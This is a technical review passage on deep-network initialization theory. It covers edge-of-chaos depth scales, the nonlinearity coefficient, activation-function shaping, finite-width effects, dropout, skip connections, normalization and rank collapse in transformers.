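Convolution adds a further problem because each layer mixes neighbouring positions, which blurs spatial patterns and gives each pattern its own depth scale. If mixing multiplies a pattern by λ at each layer, its depth scale is −1/ln(λ f′(c*)). Spatially uniform patterns have λ = 1, which gives the usual ξ_c. A pattern with λ = 0.9 has a depth scale of about 9.5 layers even on the edge. On CIFAR-10, orthogonal networks with this blurring reached 100% training accuracy at almost every depth tested, except for an 8,192-layer network whose training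 stopped early. But their test accuracy fell as depth increased, and the deepest did only slightly better than a fully connected network.

The remedy was to give initial weight only to the centre of each patch, so that the layers at first do not mix neighbouring positions, and to make those central weights orthogonal. Xiao and colleagues trained a 10,000-layer tanh network this way, without skip connections or normalization. It reached 99% test accuracy on MNIST and 82% on CIFAR-10, and the number of passes through the data needed for training did not depend on depth. A 2,048-layer network with the blurring orthogonal weights reached about 70% on CIFAR-10.

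The 10,000-layer network had 128 channels, so its depth was about 78 times its width and the infinite-width formulas were not guaranteed to apply. Orthogonal matrices preserve length at any width, which probably explains why the prediction held so far outside its assumptions. The result is historically important because it showed that initialization alone can make extreme depth trainable. But it gave no reason to use such depth, since test performance levelled off after tens or hundreds of layers, and a 50-layer network that kept the images at a higher resolution reached 89.9% on CIFAR-10.

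### The nonlinearity coefficient

The most sustained criticism of the depth scale comes from George Philipp, who set out to predict test error before training. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, introduced a measure that applies to almost any network with a usable gradient:

NLC = √( E[Tr(J Cov_x Jᵀ)] / Tr(Cov_f) ).

Cov_x and Cov_f are the covariance matrices of the inputs and outputs over the dataset. Tr (the trace) is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, so the denominator is the total variance of the outputs. The numerator is the total variance the outputs would have if the local slope at an average input continued across the whole range of the data. For a linear network the two are equal and the NLC is 1.

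The function sin(kx), with x drawn from a standard Gaussian, shows how the NLC behaves. When k is 0.1, the data cover a nearly straight stretch of the curve and the NLC is almost exactly 1. When k is 10, the curve rises and falls many times within the same range and the NLC is 10. As a rule of thumb, a random change in the input of relative size 1/NLC is enough to scramble the output, so a change of 0.1% is enough in a network with an NLC of 1,000.

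Philipp and Carbonell generated 750 random fully connected architectures, 250 for each of three datasets, varying the depth, activation function, normalization, skip connections and scale of the initial parameters. They trained each with 40 starting learning rates and chose the best on held-out data. Only networks with an initial NLC between about 1 and 3 reached the lowest test errors, and error rose the further the initial NLC was from that range. Training usually reduced the NLC, but very large values stayed large. Test error correlated less well with the NLC after training than with the NLC before training.

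Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, added 552 convolutional architectures and widened the recommended range to between 1 and 5. A network with a value in this range can still perform poorly, for example because of what Philipp calls output bias, where the outputs are large but barely vary between inputs.

This evidence supports the NLC as a predictor across varied designs, but it is a weaker test of the effect of weight variance. In the fully connected study, the scale of the weight matrices ranged only from 0.9 to 1.1 times a standard value, so most of the variation in the NLC must have come from other design choices. Philipp also acknowledges that the strength of any such correlation depends on which architectures are sampled.

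### Objections and replies

Philipp objects that work on the edge of chaos relies on "signal propagation" without defining it. In practice, the phrase means that correlations between inputs survive from layer to layer, but a correlation can change without any loss of information. For example, the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have a correlation of −1, calculated without subtracting the mean. Adding 10 to every entry gives (11, 9) and (9, 11), which have a correlation of 0.98, but the difference between the two inputs stays the same. Philipp shifted the inputs of a five-layer network in this way, with a normalization step that removed the shift and the first layer's weights held fixed. The test error stayed the same even though the input correlation changed.

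The objection is weaker against the original prediction, because ξ_c has an exact definition and an experiment could refute the claim that networks train up to about 6ξ_c. In a plain tanh network whose q has settled at q*, a change in correlation means a change in distance. The objection applies fully to networks that contain normalization or shifts that later layers undo. Philipp's related complaint that the depth scale can't rank networks on the edge is correct, as the 4,000-layer comparison shows.

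A more damaging result is that Philipp and Carbonell found networks with a very high NLC that reached zero or nearly zero training error, although the 6ξ_c rule had suggested that such sensitive networks were untrainable. These networks usually needed 64-bit precision and tiny learning rates, in one case 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Philipp reports that Schoenholz and colleagues confirmed in correspondence that they had not tried very small learning rates. Philipp also trained networks at the opposite extreme, which were strongly ordered, and some of them generalized. Training them required correcting for output bias, modifying gradient descent and using sufficient numerical precision.

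Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that very wide and deep chaotic networks can fit their training data but fail to generalize, while ordered ones become harder to train but can still generalize. They also argue that the best learning rate in the chaotic phase shrinks exponentially with depth, which would explain why an ordinary search misses it. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) similarly reports that, at a fixed learning rate of 10⁻⁵, networks became untrainable with depth much faster in the ordered phase than in the chaotic phase.

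### Fitting the data and generalizing

The 6ξ_c rule holds in a narrower form. For a plain tanh network with an ordinary learning rate and a limited training budget, a depth far beyond 6ξ_c is good evidence that training will fail. Below that depth, training can probably start and succeed, though its speed also depends on saturation and the spread of the singular values. This prediction requires only the activation function, the depth and the two variances.

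The depth scale is a weaker guide to generalization, and the NLC helps to show why. In a chaotic network, each layer multiplies the mean squared stretch of J by χ₁, while the variance of the outputs stops growing once correlations reach c*. The NLC therefore grows by a factor of about √χ₁ per layer. At a weight variance of 2.5, where χ₁ is 1.13, a network that starts with an NLC near 1 reaches about 5 after 25 layers and about 70 after 70 layers. Both depths satisfy the 6ξ_c rule, but only the 25-layer network is within Philipp's recommended range. A moderately deep chaotic network can be a reasonable choice, but a deeper one can fit its training set and still do badly on new data.

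In the ordered phase, the stretch and the output variance shrink together, so the NLC stays moderate while the outputs become nearly constant. Philipp concludes that order and chaos are different defects rather than two directions of the same one. Starting on the edge also doesn't guarantee generalization. The blurring convolutional networks were critical and fitted their training data, but they did worse on test images as they became deeper.

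We can learn very little about shallow networks from the depth scale. As the weights of a tanh network without biases become very large, tanh acts like a step between −1 and +1, and the slope of the correlation map at c* = 0 approaches 2/π. The depth scale then falls to about 2.2 layers, so the rule still allows 13 layers. The tanh networks in which Mingard and colleagues found a weaker bias toward simple functions had 10 layers, so by this rule they should be trainable however chaotic they are. If the chaotic phase changed what those networks learned, it did not do so by preventing them from fitting the data.

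## How the activation function governs the loss of differences between inputs

Even at the edge of chaos, where the depth scale is infinite, the correlation between two inputs still approaches 1, with the gap shrinking as a power of the depth. The activation function determines both the exponent and the constant multiplying the power.

### Why correlations drift even at the edge

On the edge, the correlation map f has a slope of exactly 1 at c = 1. Its slope at any c is σ_w² E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)], and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this average is largest when u and u′ coincide, which happens at c = 1. Hayou and colleagues use this to prove that f′(c) is below 1 for 0 ≤ c < 1, unless φ is linear. Only a linear network leaves all correlations unchanged. For any other φ, f(c) falls more slowly than c as c decreases from 1, so f(c) is greater than c and every layer raises the correlation.

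The speed of the drift depends on how sharply the map bends at c = 1. Differentiating the slope once more, with the same Gaussian identity as before, gives f″(1) = σ_w² q* E[φ″²]. In terms of the gap ε = 1 − c, the map near c = 1 is then

ε^{l+1} ≈ ε^l − κ (ε^l)², where κ = ½ σ_w² q* E[φ″²].

Taking reciprocals makes this easy to solve, because 1/(ε − κε²) is approximately 1/ε + κ. Each layer adds κ to 1/ε, so after l layers

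1 − c ≈ ε⁰ / (1 + κ ε⁰ l),

where ε⁰ is the initial gap. Once κ ε⁰ l is much larger than 1, this becomes 1 − c ≈ 1/(κl), and the initial gap no longer matters.

At the tanh test point used earlier (σ_w² = 1.761, σ_b² = 0.05), E[φ″²] is 0.323 and κ is about 0.16. In the earlier example, two images of a 3 have a correlation of 0.9, and an image of an 8 has a correlation of 0.5 with each of them. After fifty layers, the gap between the 3s (one minus their correlation) has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.055, and the gap between each 3 and the 8 has shrunk from 0.5 to about 0.1, so the 3s are still closer to each other than to the 8. After a thousand layers, both gaps are about 0.006, and the difference between them has almost disappeared.

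### ReLU at its critical point

ReLU sets half of all Gaussian pre-activations to zero, so the average of φ² is q/2 and the average of φ′² is 1/2, whatever q is. The variance map is q^l = σ_w² q^{l−1}/2 + σ_b², and χ₁ is σ_w²/2. Setting χ₁ = 1 gives σ_w² = 2. Each layer then adds σ_b² to q, so σ_b² has to be 0 to keep q from growing without limit.

The edge of chaos for ReLU is therefore a single point, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 0. Kaiming He and colleagues recommended these values in 2015, and the choice is now standard and known as He initialization. They wanted to keep the signal at a constant size and, as Hayou and colleagues note, did not analyze correlations.

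ReLU has no chaotic phase like tanh's. Without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive constant multiplies its outputs by that constant and leaves every correlation unchanged. A weight variance above 2 pushes two inputs further apart only because both signals grow.

The correlation map has a closed form. The derivative of ReLU is 1 at an active neuron and 0 at an inactive one, so E[φ′(u) φ′(u′)] is the probability that a neuron is active for both inputs, which is (π − arccos c)/(2π). Multiplying by σ_w² = 2 gives the slope of the map, and integrating the slope with f(1) = 1 gives

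c′ = [√(1 − c²) + c (π − arccos c)] / π,

where c′ is the correlation one layer later. Two unrelated inputs start at c = 0, and one layer later their correlation is 1/π, or 0.318. Putting 0.318 into the formula gives 0.494, and the next layer gives 0.605. Even exactly opposite inputs, with c = −1, reach c = 0 after one layer. Martens, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers*, iterated the map and found that 100 layers squeeze the entire range from −1 to 1 into the interval from 0.996 to 1.

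For the long-run rate, use arccos(1 − ε) ≈ √(2ε). The slope near c = 1 is then about 1 − √(2ε)/π, and integrating it gives

ε^{l+1} ≈ ε^l − s (ε^l)^{3/2}, with s = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30.

Now it is 1/√ε that grows by a constant, s/2, at each layer. After many layers √ε is about 2/(sl), and so

1 − c ≈ 4/(s² l²) = 9π²/(2l²).

At l = 100 the formula gives 0.0044, close to the 0.004 from the full map.

### What the kink costs

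The faster loss comes from neurons whose pre-activation is positive for one input and negative for the other, where ReLU cuts off part of the difference. If two inputs are a small distance d apart, the share of such neurons is proportional to d, and each loses an amount of squared distance proportional to d². The total loss is therefore proportional to d³, or ε^{3/2}. The slope of a smooth activation function hardly changes between two nearby points, so the loss is proportional to d⁴, or ε².

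When ε is small, ε^{3/2} is much larger than ε². At a gap of 0.01, a ReLU layer removes about 3% of it, while a tanh layer at the test point removes 0.16%. The formula for κ reflects this difference, since the second derivative of ReLU is an infinitely narrow spike at zero, which makes E[φ″²] infinite.

### The case for smooth activations

Hayou and colleagues concluded from the two rates, 1/l and 1/l², that smooth activation functions suit deep networks better. They tested this by comparing ReLU, tanh and ELU in networks with 200 layers of 300 neurons. ELU equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 for negative x. Its slope is continuous at zero, although its second derivative jumps there, and this is smooth enough to give the slower rate, 1/l.

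After 100 epochs of SGD on MNIST, test accuracy was 93.6% for ReLU, 97.2% for tanh and 97.6% for ELU. On CIFAR-10, ReLU reached 37% and tanh 44%. Networks that started in the ordered phase stayed at chance, about 10%, on both datasets.

These test accuracies reflect training speed more than generalization. On MNIST, ReLU had reached only 67% after 10 passes and 89% after 50, so it was still catching up when the experiment ended. The decay rate isn't the only factor, because tanh was well behind ELU after 10 passes (90% against 96%) although both lose differences as 1/l. Hayou and colleagues suggest that saturation slowed tanh down.

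Results are less favourable on ImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs in a thousand categories. In *Deep Learning without Shortcuts*, Zhang, Botev and Martens (2022) trained critical networks on it without skip connections or normalization. With 50 layers, ReLU was more accurate than tanh, by 63.7% to 55.7% with SGD and by 72.6% to 70.6% with K-FAC, an optimizer that rescales its steps using an estimate of the loss's curvature. With 101 layers, tanh did better only with SGD, by 54.0% to 41.6%. The comparison is less clear because the paper lists σ_w = 1.302 and σ_b = 0.02 for tanh, whereas the edge at that σ_w requires a σ_b of about 0.2. Either the listed value is a misprint or the tanh networks were somewhat chaotic.

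Smoothness also doesn't guarantee a usable edge. According to Caesar, GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have an unstable fixed point q* over the part of the edge where signals are small. In a deep network initialized there, signals drift to large values, where both functions approximate ReLU. Sigmoid and softplus have no point on the edge with a bias variance of zero or more.

### Linearity against preservation

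Tanh has a line of critical points, and κ varies greatly along it. For small z the second derivative of tanh is about −2z, so near the end of the line at σ_w² = 1 and σ_b² = 0, κ is about 2q*². Halving q* there makes the loss of differences four times slower. The table gives approximate gaps after 100 layers for pairs of inputs that start with gaps of 0.5 and 0.1, like the images above.

| Critical network | κ | Initial gap 0.5 | Initial gap 0.1 |
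|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.24, σ_b² = 0.002 | 0.022 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.76, σ_b² = 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| ReLU, σ_w² = 2, σ_b² = 0 | infinite | 0.003 | 0.003 |

All three networks satisfy χ₁ = 1, but after 100 layers the first network still clearly separates an 8 from two 3s, while the ReLU network barely does.

However, if the activation function preserves every difference between inputs, the network can compute only a linear map. Martens and colleagues illustrate this with the activation function ReLU(x + a) − a, where a is 10¹⁰⁰. For any realistic x this equals x, so correlations survive perfectly at any depth. The biases could in principle undo the shift and recover an ordinary ReLU network, but gradient descent would have to change the parameters by a factor of around 10¹⁰⁰, so in practice it finds only linear functions. A well-behaved correlation map is therefore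 necessary but not sufficient for training a deep network.

Hayou and colleagues propose matching the loss of differences between inputs to the network's depth L by choosing the point on the edge where 1/κ is about L. For tanh networks trained on MNIST, they compared this rule with a search over bias settings σ_b in steps of 0.02. At depth 30, the rule gave σ_b = 0.071 and the best value in the search was 0.08. At depth 200, the rule gave 0.022 and the best value was 0.02, but 0.02 was the smallest value they tried, so a smaller one might have done better.

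Caesar found a similar rule by sending 128 pairs of inputs through random tanh networks and estimating how much information about their initial similarity survived. Along the edge, this information stayed constant until κL reached about 2, then fell. The most nonlinear network that loses nothing by this measure has q* = 0.31 at 32 layers and q* = 0.14 at 96 layers. The second value is the edge point in the table's first row.

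### Reshaping the activation function

Changing the activation function gives more control over the correlation map than changing the variances, which has a limited effect, and none for ReLU. *Activation function design for deep networks* (2021) points out that a function closer to linear brings the whole correlation map closer to the identity, which slows the loss of differences between inputs at every layer, not only in the limit of great depth.

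Martens and colleagues' Deep Kernel Shaping starts from the correlation map of the entire network and works back to the single layer. It replaces φ(x) with γ(φ(αx + β) + δ) and chooses the four constants to meet four conditions. Two of them keep q at 1 and stop errors in q from growing. The other two require that unrelated inputs stay unrelated and that the map of the whole network has a slope of 1.5 at c = 1. The network can still represent the same functions because its weights and biases could absorb the constants.

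In a plain network of 100 layers, a total slope of 1.5 means a slope of 1.5^{1/100}, or about 1.004, at each layer. Such a network is slightly chaotic, with c* = 0, but correlations are still far from that limit after 100 layers. Because the correlation map is convex between 0 and 1, a pair of inputs that starts with correlation 0.9 ends between 0.85 and 0.9, and a pair that starts at 0.5 ends between 0.25 and 0.5. In a critical ReLU network of the same depth, both pairs end at about 0.997.

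Martens and colleagues tested the method mainly on ImageNet, using networks of about 100 layers with the skip connections and normalization removed. With K-FAC, these networks trained as fast as a standard ResNet, an image network that has both components, and much faster than networks on the edge of chaos. With SGD, they trained more slowly than the ResNet. Total slopes of 1.01 and 100 worked nearly as well as 1.5, but training was much slower at 1.001, where the network is too linear, and at 10,000, where it is too chaotic. The experiments were tuned for training speed, so they support a claim about trainability. Test accuracy was a few percentage points below the ResNet's.

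The method works less well with ReLU, because scaling ReLU's input has the same effect as scaling its output and one of the four constants is wasted. Zhang and colleagues turned instead to the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a slope α rather than setting them to zero. With σ_w² = 2/(1 + α²) and no biases, its correlation map is

c′ = c + (1 − α)² / (π(1 + α²)) × [√(1 − c²) − c arccos c].

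This is the ReLU map when α = 0 and the identity when α = 1. They choose α so that two unrelated inputs leave the network with a correlation of 0.9 or 0.95. For a plain network of 100 layers and a target of 0.9, α is about 0.57. Every neuron still has a kink, and the gap between inputs still shrinks as 1/l² in the long run, but at realistic depths the constant factor can matter more than the exponent. After 100 layers of this network, unrelated inputs have a gap of 0.1, while at the second tanh point in the table no pair with a positive initial correlation has a gap much above 0.06.

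On ImageNet, 101-layer networks with the tailored slope reached a validation accuracy of 70.0% with SGD, against 41.6% for ReLU with He initialization. With K-FAC, the figures were 74.2% and 71.8%. Since the better optimizer removed most of the advantage seen under SGD, most of that advantage probably came from trainability. Standard ResNets still did better, at about 78%. Going from 50 to 101 layers raised their accuracy by about 1.5 points but lowered that of the tailored networks by 0.4 to 1 point, even though reshaping the activation function had made the extra layers trainable.

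For smooth functions, Zhang and colleagues keep χ₁ = 1 and set f″(1) to τ/L, trying values of τ from 0.2 to 0.5. Because κ is half of f″(1), κL is then between 0.1 and 0.25. Hayou and colleagues' rule sets κL to about 1, and Caesar's sets it to about 2. All three make the loss per layer inversely proportional to depth, but their constants differ by a factor of up to 20. The tasks, architectures and criteria also differed, and nobody has shown that one value suits them all.

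*Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) presents activation functions that keep pre-activations Gaussian in layers of any width, so the computed edge is exact for narrow networks too. Caesar used the compression rule to choose the leaky slope for networks with 96 layers of 64 neurons. After two passes through MNIST, these shaped networks reached 92.5% accuracy, excluding the 21 of 100 that diverged, while ReLU networks with He initialization reached 49%. At a third of the learning rate, all 100 shaped networks averaged 91%. They also had a rescaled first layer and a small correction for finite width, so the slope may not account for the whole difference.

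Theorists now use shaped activations to model very deep networks. *Deep Neural Nets as Hamiltonians* (2025) analyzes z + ψz³/(3L), where ψ is a constant and L is the depth, so each layer becomes closer to linear as the network gets deeper. For such activations κ falls as 1/L², so in the limit of infinite width a deeper network loses less of the difference between two inputs over its whole depth than a shallower one. *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs* (2026) continues this line of work.

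## Finite width, dropout, skip connections, normalization and attention

The infinite-width formulas have so far been applied mostly to plain stacks of fully connected layers. Networks used in practice have finite width, and most also contain skip connections, normalization or attention. Each of these changes the variance map, the correlation map or both, sometimes so much that no boundary between order and chaos remains.

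### The edge at finite width

In a layer of N neurons, the average of φ′² differs a little from its expected value, so the factor by which a layer stretches the distance between two nearby inputs varies from layer to layer. Caesar tracks the logarithm of the squared distance, which turns this product of random factors into a sum of random steps, or a random walk. Each step is

ln σ_w² + ln[(1/N) Σ_j φ′(z_j)² η_j²],

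where η_j is the difference between the two inputs at neuron j, scaled to unit variance. At infinite width the bracket equals E[φ′²], so every step is ln χ₁ and the earlier result returns. At finite width the average step is, to first order,

ln χ₁ + a₁/N,

where a₁ is a negative constant that depends on the activation function and q*. It is negative mainly because the average logarithm of a fluctuating quantity is lower than the logarithm of its average. Caesar gives a simple example. If each layer multiplied the squared distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, its mean over many networks would stay the same, but most networks would lose 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99.

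For tanh at σ_b² = 0.05, a₁ is −1.68. To keep the typical distance constant, χ₁ must therefore be slightly above 1, which requires a weight variance about 7.9/N higher than the infinite-width theory gives. At width 64, this correction raises the critical weight variance from 1.76 to 1.88, and in simulations it is about 1.90. A narrow network that the standard formula places exactly on the edge is therefore in the ordered phase, and the effect compounds with depth. When gradients pass back through 96 tanh layers of width 64, Caesar finds that their squared size typically (in the median) falls to 8% of what it was on the infinite-width edge, but only to 83% on the corrected edge.

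The average distance over many networks behaves differently, because a few networks in which the distance has grown very large dominate it. On the infinite-width edge, the average grows slowly with depth while the typical distance shrinks, so the critical point for the average lies at a smaller weight variance. Anyone who trains a single network will usually get the typical behaviour. This difference explains an earlier disagreement. Simulations of single networks had found the transition at a larger weight variance, but Grosvenor and Jefferson (2021), in *The edge of chaos*, used methods from quantum field theory to expand in the ratio of depth to width and found that the critical point did not move. They warned that this conclusion "should however be regarded with skepticism" because their theory breaks down at that point. Caesar points out that the expansion describes averages over networks.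 At a fixed depth l, a small shift of the critical point also looks just like a correction proportional to l/N, since e^{al/N} ≈ 1 + al/N.

The correction made little difference to training. Caesar trained tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two passes through the data. With 32 layers, they averaged 95.17% test accuracy on the corrected edge and 95.13% on the uncorrected one. With 96 layers, the figures were 90.3% and 89.3%. Neither difference exceeds the statistical error. The corrected 32-layer networks trained slightly faster, reaching 85% training accuracy in 159 steps instead of 164. The position along the edge mattered far more. Networks with 96 layers, σ_w² = 1 and no biases reached only 71%.

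### Depth, width and Gaussian pre-activations

The squared distance also varies between networks of the same width and depth. The variance of its logarithm grows by a fixed amount per layer, about 4/N for tanh at σ_b² = 0.05 according to Caesar's figures, so after L layers the standard deviation of the logarithm is about 2√(L/N). With 96 layers of 64 neurons, this is 2.4, and the squared distance in one network can easily be ten times larger or smaller than the typical value. With 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, it is 0.6, so one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of less than two.

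This spread depends on L/N, which has to be small for the infinite-width theory to hold. The same ratio limits how much information a deep network retains about how similar two inputs are. Caesar estimates that it retains at most ½ log₂(1 + 1.2 N/L) bits per pair, which is 1.9 bits for 100 layers of 1,000 neurons and 0.4 bits for 96 layers of 64.

The effect is smaller in Mingard and colleagues' networks, where a width of 40 would move the edge by about 0.2 in σ_w² at a bias variance of 0.05. That shift could change the phase of a network that starts near the edge, but not of one far inside the chaotic phase.

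*Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* questions the theory's more basic assumption that pre-activations are Gaussian. The experiment passed one CIFAR-10 image through 100-layer networks, with 10,000 random draws of the weights for each design. A statistical test of the resulting pre-activations rejected a Gaussian distribution for ReLU at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, but for tanh only at width 10.

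With 10,000 draws, such a test can detect departures too small to matter. The departures come only from differences in q between networks, so the two activation functions probably give different results because q responds differently to disturbances. In a tanh network, q returns to q* after each disturbance, but in a critical ReLU network it has no particular value to return to. The disturbances therefore accumulate, and the variance of ln q grows by about 5/N per layer. After 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, the variance is 0.5, enough for q to differ between networks by a factor of two.

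The same paper found that width affects correlations, which the infinite-width maps cannot reproduce because they do not include width. When the width rose from 10 to 100, correlations approached 1 more slowly in tanh networks but faster in ReLU networks. Caesar's negative drift explains the direction of the effect in tanh networks. The effect in ReLU networks is harder to explain because the signal size drifts along with the distance.

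### Dropout removes the critical point

Dropout sets each neuron's output to zero with probability 1 − ρ and divides the surviving outputs by ρ, so that the average output stays the same. The argument that f(1) = 1 assumed that identical inputs have identical representations at every layer. This assumption fails under dropout because each pass through the network drops a different random set of neurons, so two copies of the same image have different representations after one layer.

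*Dropout Universality* writes the correlation between the two copies after one layer as 1 − h. Without biases, h is the dropout rate, 1 − ρ. With biases, h is the dropout rate multiplied by (q* − σ_b²)/q*, which makes it smaller, because both copies receive the same biases. Since h is above zero, c = 1 is no longer a fixed point, and correlations settle below 1 even in what was the ordered phase. The sharp boundary between the phases becomes a gradual transition. If both passes dropped the same neurons, c = 1 would remain a fixed point.

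Schoenholz and colleagues had already shown that dropout destroys the critical point. The 2026 scaling laws describe what replaces it. With a smooth activation function on the old edge, the gap ε = 1 − c now follows

ε^{l+1} ≈ h + ε^l − κ(ε^l)².

The gap stops changing at √(h/κ), where the slope of the map is 1 − 2√(κh). For weak dropout, the depth scale is therefore about 1/(2√(κh)), which is proportional to h^{−1/2}. With ReLU, the loss term is proportional to ε^{3/2} instead of ε², and the same calculation gives a depth scale proportional to h^{−1/3}. A tenfold increase in the depth scale requires a hundredfold cut in dropout for a smooth activation function and a thousandfold cut for ReLU.

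Dropping even 1% of neurons reduces the depth scale at the tanh test point used earlier from infinity to about 13 layers. For ReLU without biases, dropout multiplies the whole correlation map by ρ, so the depth scale is about 6 layers at a 1% dropout rate and just over 2 at 10%. By the 6ξ_c rule, a plain ReLU network with 10% dropout would stop being trainable at about 14 layers.

The paper uses this theory to argue for concentrating dropout near the input. In its experiments, the gains were most consistent in fully connected networks and smaller in transformers. People normally switch dropout off when they use or examine a network, so the function it computes at initialization then has the same phase as if the network had no dropout.

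### Skip connections slow the decay

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes a change to the signal rather than a replacement for it. Yang and Schoenholz (2017), in *Mean Field Residual Networks*, analyzed random residual networks, which have a skip connection around every layer. In the simplest version,

x^l = x^{l−1} + φ(z^l),

where z^l is a random linear function of x^{l−1} plus a bias.

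With tanh, each layer adds at most 1 to the mean square of x, which therefore grows roughly in proportion to depth. By layer l, the newest contribution is only about 1/l of the total. This slows the loss of information about the inputs. In a plain tanh network with very large weights and no biases, each layer multiplies a small correlation by about 2/π, so only 1% of it remains after ten layers. In the residual network the same mechanism affects only the new contribution, and the correlation changes by

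c^l ≈ c^{l−1} [1 − (1 − 2/π)/l].

The product of these factors decays as l^{−0.36} rather than exponentially. The correlation at layer 100 is still about 43% of its value at layer 10.

A fuller version of the network applies a second set of random weights and biases to φ(z) before adding it to the signal. The correlation then approaches a limit between 0 and 1, with an exponent between 0.36 and 0.5. The limit and the exponent depend only on the ratio of the second set's bias variance to its weight variance. Raising this ratio moves the limit smoothly toward 1 without reaching it, so no line in the plane of variances separates an ordered phase from a chaotic one. Yang and Schoenholz describe these networks as hovering over the edge of chaos, which is a fair description of their slow decay.

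Gradients in these networks cannot vanish, because the skip connection passes them back unchanged. Each layer of the simple version multiplies the squared gradient by 1 + σ_w² E[φ′²]. As the signal grows and tanh saturates, E[φ′²] falls in proportion to 1/√l, so over L layers the squared gradient grows by a factor of about exp(1.06 σ_w √L). With σ_w = 1, this factor is roughly 40,000 over 100 layers and two billion over 400. If the growth per layer had stayed constant after the first 100 layers at their average rate, the factor over 400 layers would have been about 3 × 10¹⁸. To keep the total growth fixed as depth increases, σ_w² has to fall as 1/L, and deeper residual networks did train best with smaller weight variances.

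With ReLU, the signal itself grows exponentially. In one simulation, each layer more than doubled the signal's mean square, and the signal overflowed the computer's number format after about 100 layers. Correlations approach 1 as 1/l² at every weight variance, so this design has no order–chaos line either. The model omits normalization, which practical residual networks use to keep the signal from growing.

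### What normalization does to the two maps

Layer normalization takes a layer's activity for one input, subtracts the mean over neurons and divides by the standard deviation. In a wide random layer, the mean of the pre-activations is already close to zero, so only the division matters. Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) explain in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* that layer normalization resets q to 1 and leaves the correlation between two signals unchanged.

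The variance map therefore no longer matters. The correlation map changes too, because the activation function now always receives pre-activations with a variance of 1. For a plain network with normalization just before each activation function, the earlier formulas give a slope at c = 1 of

χ₁ = E[φ′(ζ)²] / (E[φ(ζ)²] + σ_b²/σ_w²).

χ₁ depends on the weight and bias variances only through their ratio. For tanh, the two averages are 0.464 and 0.394, so the edge of chaos is the line σ_b² = 0.07 σ_w². Without biases, χ₁ is 1.18 and the network is chaotic at every weight variance. For ReLU, both averages are 1/2, so a network without biases is critical at every weight variance, and any positive bias variance puts it in the ordered phase.

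The weight variance cancels because normalization removes any change of scale. If the biases are zero, multiplying all the weights that feed into a normalization layer by 10 also multiplies the pre-activations, their mean and their standard deviation by 10. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation then gives the same numbers as before, so the network computes the same initial function. Nonzero biases would have to be multiplied by 10 as well. In practice, the cancellation is very slightly inexact because of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

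The scale of the weights still affects training. Making the weights ten times larger leaves the function unchanged, so a given change to a weight has a tenth of the effect and the gradient is a tenth as large. A step at the same learning rate then changes the weights by a hundredth as much relative to their size. The initial weight variance in such a layer therefore acts more like a learning-rate setting than a choice of phase.

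Batch normalization instead computes each neuron's mean and standard deviation over a batch of B training examples. Since a neuron adds the same bias for every example, subtracting the batch mean removes the biases, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the weights. Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* that σ_w² and σ_b² then have no effect on the signal, so there is no phase diagram.

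In a deep network with batch normalization, all pairs of examples in a batch usually approach the same correlation. Subtracting the batch mean leaves them with a correlation of −1/(B − 1), where B is the batch size, which is almost zero in a large batch. ReLU raises this to about 1/π, and the next normalization brings it back to nearly zero. The original correlations fade by a factor of 0.733 per layer, which gives a depth scale of about 3 layers.

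Gradients explode in this state. With ReLU and large batches, each layer multiplies the squared gradient by π/(π − 1), or about 1.467, which compounds to about 200 million over 50 layers. Yang and colleagues prove that the factor exceeds 1 for every non-constant activation function that brings the batch to this symmetric state. A linear function has the smallest factor, (B − 2)/(B − 3), where B is the batch size. Small differences between whole batches also grow. In one demonstration, two batches of 64 that differed in a single example became nearly uncorrelated as they passed through the layers. Batch normalization thus makes a plain network chaotic in this sense at every setting. The explosion may be a poor guide to later training, however, because a single optimization step greatly reduced the differences in gradient size between layers, provided the gradients were small enough to compute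 with.

These cancellations don't apply when a network adds a layer's output to a skip connection before normalizing. Multiplying the layer's weights by 10 then gives the layer a larger share of the normalized sum. Most language models combine skip connections and normalization in this way, so the scale of their weights still matters.

### Rank collapse in transformers

A transformer, the design behind current language models, represents a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. An attention layer multiplies each vector by learned query, key and value matrices to get the token's query, key and value. It computes a score for every pair of tokens from the query of one and the key of the other. For each query, it converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the values. A small fully connected network then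 processes each token separately.

When the query and key weights are small, the attention scores are close to zero and each token receives nearly the same average. The tokens then become alike. Researchers call this rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. In 2021, Yihe Dong and colleagues showed that a network made only of attention layers collapses at a doubly exponential rate in depth.

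A skip connection slows the collapse by adding each token's own vector back. Let r be the average correlation between tokens, and s the variance scale of the value weights divided by the squared strength of the skip connection. For uniform attention over a long sequence, followed by normalization, Giorlandino and Goldt's equations reduce to

r′ = (1 + s) r / (1 + s r).

Each layer therefore multiplies the ratio r/(1 − r) by 1 + s. If s = 1 and the tokens start with a correlation of 0.1, the correlation reaches 0.99 after ten layers. For r/(1 − r) to grow less than tenfold over 60 layers, s must be below about 0.04. The required strength of the skip connection therefore depends on the depth.

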